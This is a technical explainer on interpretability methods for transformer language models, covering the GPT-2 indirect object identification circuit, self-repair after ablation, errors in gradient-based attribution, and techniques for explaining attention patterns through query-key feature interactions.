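The MLPs that GPT-2 small relies on for indirect object identification (IOI) interact strongly. When Wang and colleagues ablated any single MLP after the first, little changed, but ablating all eleven together lowered the average logit difference to −1.1. Someone who ablated them only one at a time could easily have concluded that they don't matter for the task.

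### Heads that oppose the right answer

The IOI circuit contains a real case of cancellation. Wang and colleagues sorted its 26 heads into seven groups. In the table, 10.7 means head 7 of layer 10, counting both from zero. The descriptions refer to the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
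| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and record where it was |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Record the same thing by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers' queries away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
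| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly take over copying when the name movers are missing |

To find the last steps of the circuit, Wang and colleagues patched only the path from each head to the logits. They let later MLPs respond but not later heads, so their "direct effect" is slightly broader than the formula above. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 had large positive effects, and 10.7 and 11.10 had large negative ones. Layer 10 therefore contains both a strong name mover (10.0) and a strong negative head (10.7), but its attention output is only the sum of these two and the layer's other ten heads.

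Name movers and negative heads look very similar apart from the sign. On average, the name movers gave "Mary" 59% of their attention. To test whether the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, passed it through a head's OV circuit, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest logits. Each name mover passed this test for over 95% of names, compared with under 20% for an average head. When the researchers flipped the sign of the OV circuit, the negative heads passed for 98% of names, compared with 12% for an average head.

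Removing the negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, improves performance on this task. In a version of the circuit that already lacked 11.10, removing 10.7 raised the average logit difference from 3.13 to 4.07. In a version that already lacked 10.7, removing 11.10 raised it from 3.27 to 4.07.

Opposite errors can also cancel in a faithfulness score. Wang and colleagues tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without negative or backup heads. Its logit difference was within about 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. The simpler circuit therefore scored better, though it omits two heads with large effects. Its weakness appeared only in a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checks whether they still agree. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole groups of heads, the full model often did much better than the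 13-head circuit, while the 26-head circuit stayed close to the model. Both circuits did worse when the removed sets were chosen to maximize disagreement with the model. For some of these sets, the 26-head circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

### What the negative heads do elsewhere

Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative heads keep the model from being too confident when it makes a mistake. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found a more specific role. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves "war" more likely. In IOI the right answer is a word that has already appeared, so the same behaviour looks harmful.

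They checked this in the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. For 95.7% of tokens, a query built from the prediction of a token matches that token better than any other.

They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. On the output side, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers the logit of the token it attends to. On the attention side, they kept only the tokens that the model was already predicting strongly. They compared the resulting predictions with the model's normal ones using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

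$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{only copy suppression}}}{D_{\text{head ablated}}}$$

If ablating the head changed the predictions by 0.0100 and keeping only copy suppression changed them by 0.0023, copy suppression would account for 77% of the head's effect. The measured share was 76.9%. Restricting only the attention side kept 95.2% of the effect, and restricting only the output side kept 81.1%, so most of the effect that copy suppression doesn't explain is on the output side.

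A layer total of +0.2 may therefore hide two useful heads, which measuring each head separately would reveal. But effects can also cancel within a head, for example between two tokens it attends to. They can cancel across prompts too. If a head adds 1 to the logit difference on half the prompts and subtracts 1 on the other half, its average effect is zero. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, reduce this risk by taking the absolute value of each estimated effect before averaging, which would give 1 here.

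Whole layers can also partly cancel each other. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, adjacent layers partly opposed each other. The cosine similarity between their contributions averaged about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4. At −0.2, two contributions of length 1 add up to a vector of length 1.26, compared with 1.41 if they were unrelated. A researcher who treats two adjacent layers as one node would see only this sum, which somewhat understates how much the layers write.

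Patrawala and colleagues didn't find this pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain the negative heads in that model's IOI circuit. The pattern also concerns the overall direction of each layer's output, and two layers whose outputs oppose each other overall may still push a particular answer's score in the same direction. They did find by intervention that a layer adjusts how strongly it corrects the previous layer's output. Ablating a layer in a model with this pattern therefore probably also removes part of the next layer's correction, which makes the ablation look less damaging than it otherwise would.

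### Compensation after an ablation

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give an example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit of the correct token. If nothing else changed, ablating it would lower the logit by 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. They call the difference self-repair:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}} = -0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$$

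Different mechanisms can produce the same ablation result. Suppose an early head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7. If a researcher ablates the head, the MLP stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. That is arguably the right answer, since the head's net contribution was only 0.3. Suppose instead that the MLP does nothing, but a backup head adds 0.7 when the early head is missing. The logit again falls by 0.3, even though the early head contributed the full 1.0 in the ordinary run. To tell these cases apart, the researcher has to measure what the later components contribute both before and after the ablation.

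When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had started copying "Mary", and the negative head 10.7 had switched to a positive effect. The order of removal also mattered. In a version of the circuit without 9.9 and 10.0, removing the last name mover, 9.6, raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

McDougall and colleagues later measured how much each head after the name movers contributed to this recovery. The two negative heads accounted for 39%. With the name movers gone, the model predicted "Mary" less strongly, so these heads had less to suppress. The backup heads instead attend less to a name when the name movers are already copying it, and more when the name movers are missing.

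It isn't clear what the backup heads detect. McDougall and colleagues edited the signal these heads receive, removing the direction that directly raises the correct name's logit. This made little difference to most of the heads, so those heads must be responding to something else in the name movers' output.

### The same effect in whole layers and single heads

McGrath and colleagues studied compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a player is known for. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from other prompts, and measured every layer's direct effect before and after each ablation.

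For most layers and prompts, ablating a layer did less damage than the loss of its direct effect alone would cause, even though ablation also deprives later layers of an input they may need. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more. Later MLPs, which had been lowering the logit of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation tracked the direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance.

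McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. But McGrath and colleagues trained their model without dropout, so compensation doesn't require it.

Ablating a whole attention layer is a drastic change, and Rushing and Nanda thought the results might be cleaner for single heads. They ablated heads one at a time in several model families, using a million tokens of general text for the smaller models. Many heads in later layers still showed self-repair, and it was just as messy. The amount varied greatly between tokens for the same head. On some tokens the model overcompensated, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Self-repair is therefore not simply a side effect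 of ablating large units.

One proposed explanation is that the residual stream holds an estimate of the answer, and each layer corrects some of the remaining error. If one head doesn't make its usual correction, the error stays in the residual stream, where a later head can correct it. Rushing and Nanda found some evidence for this. When they fed the output of a head in GPT-2 medium back into that head's own input, the head contributed less, as we would expect if its correction had already been made. But they also note that some heads, such as induction heads, don't seem to have backups, so the explanation probably covers only part of what models do.

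### Recovery from the normalisation scale

Studies that treat heads and MLPs as nodes usually leave out the normalisation steps between them. Rushing and Nanda expected later heads and MLPs to account for nearly all self-repair, but found that the final normalisation contributes a substantial share.

Ablating a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, because the head's output tends to point in a similar direction to the rest of the stream. The final normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. Let $S$ be the scale in the ordinary run and $S'$ the scale after the ablation. If the head feeds only into the final normalisation, then

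$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose a logit is 10, measured from the average over all tokens, a head's direct effect on it is 0.5, and the scale shrinks so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit then changes by $0.02 \times 10 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.31$, so a 2% change in scale hides 0.19 of the expected 0.5. The effect is smaller for a logit difference, because the change in scale enlarges both logits and much of the increase cancels. With the IOI average difference of 3.56 in place of 10, the same change in scale would hide only 0.06.

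Rushing and Nanda tested this in Pythia-160M, a small open model in which each layer's attention and MLP run in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after a head in the last layer. For one of these heads, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The normalisation scale shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, on 99% when they used the head's average output, and on all of them when they used zero. For another head in that layer, zeroing sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been helping. This is another reason to be careful with zero ablation, which Wang and colleagues had already found noisy.

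Across models, the scale made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. Rushing and Nanda call this figure directional rather than precise. They limited the share on each token to between 0% and 100% because the raw ratios were often extreme, and a different cut-off would have given a different average. They calculated the 30% as a share of the direct effect, but elsewhere they describe it as a share of the self-repair. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and self-repair of 0.3, 30% of the direct effect is 0.15, or half of the self-repair, while 30% of the self-repair is 0.09.

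### Neurons that stop subtracting

Rushing and Nanda ablated an attention head just before the last MLP of Pythia-160M and looked at which neurons in that MLP did the most to restore the correct logit. The top neuron usually lowered the correct logit in the ordinary run and lowered it less after the ablation. The MLP as a whole almost always raised the correct logit, so an analysis of its total output would not have shown that some of its neurons were offsetting the head's effect.

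A few neurons often account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, whose MLPs have 11,008 neurons each, the neuron that contributed most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons differ between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens tested. Rushing and Nanda also suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the last layer change slightly, mostly in ways that cancel out. The contributions of the top repairing neurons can therefore add up to more than the total repair.

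This detail doesn't make the original ablation more accurate. In the first example, the logit still falls by 0.2 however many neurons the researcher can see. Changing the experiment does help, and finer access makes some of these changes possible. A researcher who can write to the normalisation scale can hold it at its ordinary value during an ablation, which removes that source of repair. The researcher can also use path patching to hold later heads fixed, so that backup heads can't compensate.

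Holding everything later in the model fixed isolates a component's direct effect and misses any effect that passes through later components. The duplicate token heads in the IOI circuit act at the second "John" and influence the answer only through later heads, so their direct effect on the logits at the last token is exactly zero. A researcher therefore needs to measure both the direct effect and the total effect. A large gap between them is a good sign that later components are responding.

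For many circuit studies, partial compensation may not matter much. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few components are usually far more important than the rest, so they stand out even if compensation shrinks their measured effects. The risk is greater for borderline components, and for automated searches that decide what to remove by ablating one part after another. McGrath and colleagues began their study because they wanted to build such a search.

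### When the gradient is nearly zero

Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, far too many to patch one by one. Researchers usually use attribution instead, but Kramár and colleagues found that it can badly underestimate the effects of queries and keys.

Suppose a head attends to "Mary" with a score of 8 and to one other token with a score of 0. Softmax gives "Mary" a weight of 0.9997. The weight can't rise above 1, so it is almost flat here as a function of the score, with a slope of 0.000335. Suppose also that patching the key at "Mary" lowers the score to −2, and that the logit difference rises by 4 for each unit of attention to "Mary".

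| Method | Change in attention to "Mary" | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Patching the key | −0.880 | −3.52 |
| Attribution at the key | −0.003 | −0.013 |
| Recomputing softmax, then attribution | −0.880 | −3.52 |

The ordinary estimate is about 260 times too small, so it would probably rank one of the most important keys near the bottom of the list. This false negative is worse than a false positive because researchers usually patch the nodes at the top of the list, which exposes false positives, but they never check the nodes at the bottom.

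The last row shows Kramár and colleagues' first correction, which computes exactly how the patched query or key changes the attention pattern and uses the gradient only from the pattern onwards. The corrected estimate is exact in this example because everything after the pattern is linear, but in a real model some error remains.

Correcting for queries only requires combining the queries from the corrupted prompt with the keys from the clean one and applying softmax again. Keys are harder because every later token's query uses them. Recomputing the full pattern separately for each patched key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. But patching one key changes only one score for each query, so the weights on all the other tokens shrink or grow by the same factor. Kramár and colleagues used this to reduce the time to the square of the length. The whole correction takes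 less compute than two ordinary runs of the model.

They tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, treating each head's query, key, value and weighted sum at each token as separate nodes. In the largest model, they compared the estimated ranking of nodes with the ranking from actual patching on a prompt about cities and countries. Many important queries and keys had very low estimates, and patching many of these changed the attention pattern a lot, as one would expect if saturation was the cause. The correction removed most of these errors.

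The correction requires the queries, the keys and the gradient with respect to the attention pattern. A researcher limited to module inputs and outputs, or to a fused kernel that never stores the pattern, can't apply it directly. Another option is to average the gradient over several points between the two activations. In the example, averaging over five evenly spaced scores from 7 to −1 gives an estimate of −3.57, close to the true −3.52. This method requires several gradient calculations instead of one, but no separate formula for the softmax.

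### Gradients that cancel

Attribution can also miss a node whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron adds 5.0 to the logit difference directly but reduces it by 4.8 through later layers, so its true total effect is 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 4%, giving −4.992, the estimated total is 0.008, which is 25 times too small.

Kramár and colleagues' second correction, GradDrop, repeats the estimate once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. It then adds up the absolute values and divides by one less than the number of layers. Suppose the model has 12 layers and the whole response runs through one of them. Blocking that layer gives 5.0, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.008. The result is $(5.0 + 10 \times 0.008)/11 = 0.46$, which is more than twice the true effect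 but ranks the neuron high enough for the researcher to test it.

On the cities prompt, GradDrop recovered the worst missed neurons. Two of these had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which fits the cancellation explanation. But GradDrop requires a backward pass for every layer. It also helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because effects that nearly cancel on one prompt often don't on another. They recommend both corrections, together called AtP\*, for a single pair of prompts. For a larger set, they recommend only the softmax correction for attention nodes and plain attribution for neurons.

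Even the corrected method can miss a node that matters, so the paper also includes a check. The researcher patches random subsets of nodes many times and compares the results with and without each node. This gives a statistical upper limit on the effect of any node outside the top of the list. The check relies on effects roughly adding up, so strong interactions between nodes can bias it.

Using larger units would avoid some of this computation, but it may make gradient estimates worse. Patching a whole layer changes the model more than patching one neuron, so a straight-line approximation is less likely to be accurate. Kramár and colleagues didn't test this, but they suggest ordinary patching for layers, which are few enough to test one by one.

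They judged all their estimates against actual patching, which can also miss a head that matters. If later layers fully make up for a missing head, patching gives that head an effect of zero. An accurate gradient estimate will then also be close to zero, however much the head contributed in the ordinary run.

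## Why did the model attend to that token?

Patching can show that a head matters without showing why it attended where it did. In the IOI task, the output of name mover 9.9 contains information copied from "Mary". A researcher who also reads the attention pattern can see that the head attended to "Mary" more than to "John". To explain the pattern, the researcher has to find out what in the query at "to" matched the key at "Mary".

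In their 2021 framework, Elhage and colleagues trace what attention heads copy while taking the attention patterns as given, and separately study the QK circuits to explain those patterns. In early 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method that did the tracing but did not explain the patterns.

### Graphs with fixed attention patterns

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) trains a network called a cross-layer transcoder to imitate a model's MLPs using features, only a few of which are active at a time. It then draws an attribution graph for each prompt. Most of the graph's nodes are active features at particular tokens, and its edges show how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer.

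Ameisen and colleagues wanted every edge to be linear, so that the contributions to a feature would add up. Attention isn't linear, because a head multiplies its attention weights by its values, and both depend on the residual stream. Suppose a head attends to a token with a weight of 0.8 and the value there is 10, so the head outputs 8. If the weight stays at 0.8, doubling the value doubles the output. But if the change in the residual stream that doubles the value also lowers the weight to 0.3, the output falls to 6. To avoid this, they froze the attention patterns, taking them from the ordinary run and treating them as constants.

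The graphs therefore show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. The experiments that checked the graphs had the same gap. Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature to see whether later features responded as the graph predicted, but they kept the attention patterns at their original values. A feature that only directed attention would have had no effect in either the graph or the experiment. This may explain why the word "National" had little influence in the graph for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which a small model completes with "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspected that the word mainly affected attention patterns.

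A clearer failure involved Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model released in 2024. The model continued "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". This is induction, in which a model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. The graph had a direct edge from "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but did not show why the model picked that word out of the sentence. Earlier methods had already explained induction, so Ameisen and colleagues conceded that their result might count as a regression.

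They reported many cases in which the missing attention circuits made their graphs "essentially useless", and said that attention wasn't central to the computation in most of their published case studies. The success of those studies is therefore weak evidence about how often a graph with frozen attention is good enough.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added a way to explain the patterns, called QK attribution. It relies on the attention score being bilinear, meaning that the score is linear in the residual stream at the query's position when the stream at the key's position is fixed, and vice versa.

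Suppose an SAE describes the normalised residual stream at positions $i$ and $j$ as

$$\hat{x}_i = \sum_a f_{ia}\, d_a + r_i, \qquad \hat{x}_j = \sum_b f_{jb}\, d_b + r_j$$

Here $f_{ia}$ is how active feature $a$ is at position $i$, $d_a$ is its direction, and $r_i$ is everything else, namely the SAE's bias term and its reconstruction error. Write $W_{QK}$ for $W_Q W_K^\top$. Substituting both sums into the attention score gives

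$$s_{ij} = \sum_a \sum_b f_{ia}\, f_{jb}\, M_{ab} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{64}}\left(\sum_a f_{ia}\, d_a W_{QK} r_j^\top + \sum_b f_{jb}\, r_i W_{QK} d_b^\top + r_i W_{QK} r_j^\top\right)$$

$$M_{ab} = \frac{d_a W_{QK}\, d_b^\top}{\sqrt{64}}$$

The double sum has one term for each pair of a query-side feature and a key-side feature. The number $M_{ab}$ depends only on the weights and the feature directions, so it is the same for every prompt. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses this to study, without running the model on any text, which features a head could match. The terms add up to the exact score if we treat the normalisation scale as a constant. In models that rotate their queries and keys, $W_{QK}$ also depends on the distance between the two tokens.

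Kamath and colleagues use a similar prompt about an Aunt Mary Sue, which stops after the second "Aunt Mary", and Haiku adds "Sue". Suppose two features are active at the final "Mary" and two at "Sue", with the activations in brackets below. Suppose also that the first row of $M$ is 1.0 and 0.1, and the second is −0.1 and 1.5. Kamath and colleagues found these features, but the numbers are invented.

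| Feature at the query | Key feature "token after 'Mary'" (3) | Key feature "name of aunt or uncle" (2) |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | 2 × 3 × 1.0 = 6.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| "Name of aunt or uncle" (1) | 1 × 3 × −0.1 = −0.3 | 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3.0 |

Ignoring the bias and error terms, the score is 9.1. Almost all of it comes from two matches, one for the token that followed "Mary" last time and one for aunts' and uncles' names. A single match between one mixture of query features and one mixture of key features would make the table's rows multiples of each other, which they aren't. Kamath and colleagues saw the same structure in the real model, with strong matches and weak cross terms. They call even this description a dramatic oversimplification because other interactions also contributed. For example, the query's bias term matched general name features, so these heads seem more likely to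 attend to names whatever the query contains.

### Which heads carry an edge

A model has many heads, and most are irrelevant to any one step of an answer. Before explaining a head's attention, a researcher therefore has to know which heads carried the information in question. Kamath and colleagues calculate a head loading, which is the part of an edge that passes through a particular head. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ in adjacent layers, the loading of head $h$ is

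$$L_h = f_s\, f_t\, \left(d_s W_V^h W_O^h\, d_t^\top\right) a^h_{ts}$$

where $a^h_{ts}$ is the weight with which the head attends from the target's token to the source's token. The part in brackets measures how well the head's OV circuit converts the source feature into the target feature. If both activations are 1, a head with a conversion strength of 2 and an attention weight of 0.9 has a loading of 1.8. A head with a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.1 has a loading of only 0.4. The researcher would then look up the QK attributions of the head with the larger loading.

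This works only if the two features are one layer apart. In the original graphs, an edge could span many layers, and information could pass through a chain of heads along the way. If a model has 12 heads per layer and information can go through any one of them or skip the layer, there are $13^5$, or 371,293, routes across five layers, even before counting the tokens it might pass through. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer. Each edge then crosses a single layer, so it can involve several heads in parallel but never a chain of them.

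The researchers also tried adding features at each attention layer's output to the original transcoder graphs, and replacing attention layers with a kind of transcoder that works across tokens, but both methods let errors build up in the residual stream from layer to layer. The new graphs instead use SAEs at every layer, so edges that pass through an MLP are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt in question. This makes the new graphs better than the original ones for explaining attention but less reliable for explaining the MLPs.

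### What happened when researchers changed the queries and keys

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carried "Sally" from its first appearance to the final "Aunt". Their QK attributions suggested that they attended both to names in general and specifically to names of aunts or uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested this by scaling down the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the input to the chosen heads' QK circuits. Haiku stopped completing the sentence with "Sally" and instead predicted generic names for aunts.

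This experiment required access fine enough to change the input to some heads' keys while leaving their values alone. Removing those features from the residual stream would also have changed the values that the heads copied, so a researcher couldn't have told whether the model had failed to find "Sally" or failed to copy it. Computing a QK attribution, however, requires only the residual stream and the weights, so it is possible even when a fused kernel never stores the attention pattern.

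To get the effect, Kamath and colleagues had to steer between 3% and 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to steer fewer than half as many. They suspect self-repair, in which a later head starts attending to "Sally" when an earlier one stops, but they left a detailed test for future work. The result does at least show that changes in the other heads' patterns, on balance, counteracted the intervention.

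Induction also requires the first "Sally" to carry the information that "Aunt" came before it. In the heads that supplied this information, "first name" features in the query matched features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." in the key. Kamath and colleagues left position out of their analysis, but position probably matters, because in a text with several titled names each name should attend to the nearest title.

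In another case, Haiku answers "grand" (big) when a French sentence asks for the opposite of "petit" (small). The earlier graph had shown features for smallness leading to features for largeness, but not what made the model reverse the meaning. QK attributions pointed to "opposite" features in the query and "adjective" features in the key. When Kamath and colleagues inhibited the "opposite" features in the query, the model began to predict "petit" and near-synonyms such as "faible". Inhibiting the "adjective" features in the key had a similar but smaller effect. These tests show when the heads become active, but not how their OV circuits turn "small" into "large".

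In the multiple-choice case, the question was what year World War II ended, and option B was 1945. The keys at the correct option contained "correct answer" features. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a matching feature in the query for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" features at option B and added them at A or C, only in the keys, the model's answer changed accordingly. The heads therefore select whichever option the model has already marked as correct. How the model determines that 1945 is correct remains unexplained, because the graph traces the "correct answer" features back partly to reconstruction errors that nobody can interpret.

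A fourth case shows most directly what frozen patterns leave out. Haiku answers yes when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and no when asked whether it is red. In both graphs the decisive features received their input from fairly generic features at "banana", which didn't explain the different answers. But different heads carried that input. The heads that Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and discordance heads attended to it when the colour didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in these heads' queries moved attention from the concordance heads to the discordance heads and changed the answer from yes to no.

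Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the stated one, but found no clear evidence that it does. The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. They also found that enlarging the output of a single concordance or discordance head could flip the answer. This shows what such a head can do when its output is unusually large, but is weaker evidence about its role in an ordinary run.

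### A high score can still lose

QK attribution explains attention scores, but what a head copies depends on the attention pattern, which is determined only by the differences between tokens' scores. Suppose the "Aunt Mary Sue" prompt also mentioned an Aunt Jane, and that "Jane" had the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at the same strength as "Sue" but not the "token after 'Mary'" feature. Its score would be 0.4 + 3.0 = 3.4, against 9.1 for "Sue". If these were the only two tokens, "Sue" would get 99.7% of the attention. Removing the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from both keys lowers the scores to 5.7 for "Sue" and 0 for "Jane", and "Sue" still gets 99.7%. The feature accounts for over a third of the score for "Sue" but doesn't affect how attention is split between the two names, though it would increase the attention to "Sue" relative to tokens that aren't names.

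Kamath and colleagues can compute the attributions for every competing token, including negative ones. They list as a limitation that a researcher has to search by hand for the important cases where something kept attention away from a token.

The lists are also long. Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders had around a hundred active features per token, and a hundred features at each of two tokens would give 10,000 pairs for one head. One early proposal, *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, learns a mask that discards most pairs, on the grounds that many of them only add noise to the scores. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) instead assumes that a single feature at each token is enough to define a rule, but acknowledges that attention could depend on several interactions.

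Researchers can also split the model's weights into components. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) does this for the heads in the IOI circuit. In one case, editing one query component for names and one key component for tokens that follow names removed the induction pattern entirely. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) writes attention scores as sums over pairs of such components. In the language model it examines, attention to the previous token isn't confined to one head, so explaining each head's scores separately could miss what the heads have in common.

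### Scoring signals by their effect on softmax

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, deal with competition between tokens directly. Their method, ACC++, starts by factoring a head's QK matrix with singular value decomposition, a standard way to write a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

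Each part pairs a query-side direction $u_k$ with a key-side direction $v_k$, with strength $\sigma_k$. A head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 such pairs, because its queries and keys each have 64 numbers. ACC++ then splits the residual stream into the original token vector and the outputs of earlier heads and MLPs. Each combination of one earlier component and one direction is a candidate signal.

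Franco and colleagues rank the candidates by estimating how much each one changes the attention weight after softmax, averaging gradients over several points. They then remove the top-ranked signals one at a time, recomputing after each removal, until the weight falls below a threshold. They test a key-side signal by removing it from every token the head could attend to. A signal that raises all the competing scores equally, like the aunt feature in the example with "Sue" and "Jane", therefore does not count as a reason for the attention.

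*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) introduced the original version of the method, which used a linear substitute for softmax and considered components and directions separately. Its circuits averaged 639 edges on IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, compared with 154 for ACC++. In Gemma 2 2B, the number fell from 7,086 to 215. A smaller circuit isn't necessarily more accurate, but removing the signals in the smaller ones was still enough to stop the heads from attending to the same tokens. That criterion concerns attention rather than the model's answer, but Franco and colleagues also found that removing some of the signals on IOI prompts often affected the model's performance.

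Their most interesting result is that name mover 9.9's queries receive very different signals in IOI prompts where the right answer comes first, as in "Mary and John ... John gave a drink to", and prompts where it comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly ... Jack gave a basketball to". The head copies the right name in both cases. When the answer comes second, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues' automated labelling describes as the second item in a parallel pair, and 9.9 attends to the token carrying that signal. When the answer comes first, 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A circuit drawn with whole heads would show 9.9 performing the same function in both cases.

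The difference isn't the same in every model. Pythia-160M's circuits varied more with the wording of the prompt than with the order of the names. The labels are also uncertain. A language model wrote and judged them, and in a statistical test they fit better than chance for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small but only 31% in Gemma 2 2B. Finally, ACC++ can trace a signal back to the MLP that wrote it, but not to what caused the MLP to write it.

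### Testing a named feature

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, need neither an SAE nor a factored weight matrix. The researcher chooses a property that might guide attention, then collects queries together with keys that match on that property and keys that don't. For each group, the method averages the products of every query entry with every key entry, and then subtracts:

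$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}]$$

Suppose queries and keys have two entries each. The first is 1 for fruit and −1 for animals, and the second contains something unrelated. The first entries multiply to 1 in every matching pair and to −1 in every other pair, for a difference of 2. Everything else averages to the same value in both groups and cancels:

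$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The only non-zero entry shows where the head compares categories. In general, the number of independent directions in $\Delta C$, called its rank, shows how many dimensions the head uses for the property.

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on small heads they had trained on data with known properties. It recovered the right number of dimensions when the head had enough dimensions for all the properties, and failed when the head had too few. They then studied heads in Llama 3.1 8B that pick out items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, such as fruits or vehicles, took up one dimension. Swapping the keys of two items within these five dimensions moved much of the attention from one item to the other, but not all of it, so these heads must also use other information.

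Another experiment used prompts that say which object is in which box and then ask where one of the objects is. The attention heads that find the box used two or three dimensions for the order in which the objects appeared and nine or ten for the identity of the object. Swapping either alone moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. The method can also divide each attention score into a part due to order, a part due to identity and an unexplained remainder. If the two sets of dimensions overlap, the shared part is assigned to whichever property the researcher subtracts first.

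The main weakness of contrastive covariance is that the researcher has to name the property beforehand. The method is good for testing a hypothesis about which property drives a head's attention, but it can't generate one.

### Tracing credit through queries and keys

The methods above explain one head's attention at a time. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, trace credit for an answer back to the tokens in the prompt. Their method, UNPACK, starts from the answer's logit and divides the credit for each head's output among the earlier components that contributed to that head's keys, queries and values. It then repeats this for those components.

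A comparison on 100 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small tested versions that followed only keys against versions that followed queries, keys and values. With the start-of-text token excluded, the correct name received the most credit on 38% to 58% of prompts in the keys-only versions and on 98% or 99% in the fuller versions. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from queries, because the fuller versions also added values.

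A high score for the right name could also just reflect copying, so Chen and colleagues measured how much credit each of the repeated name's two appearances got for that name's logit. The second appearance, which triggers the suppression of that name in the IOI circuit, got less credit than the first, by 12 to 15 points in the fuller versions and 3 to 7 in the others.

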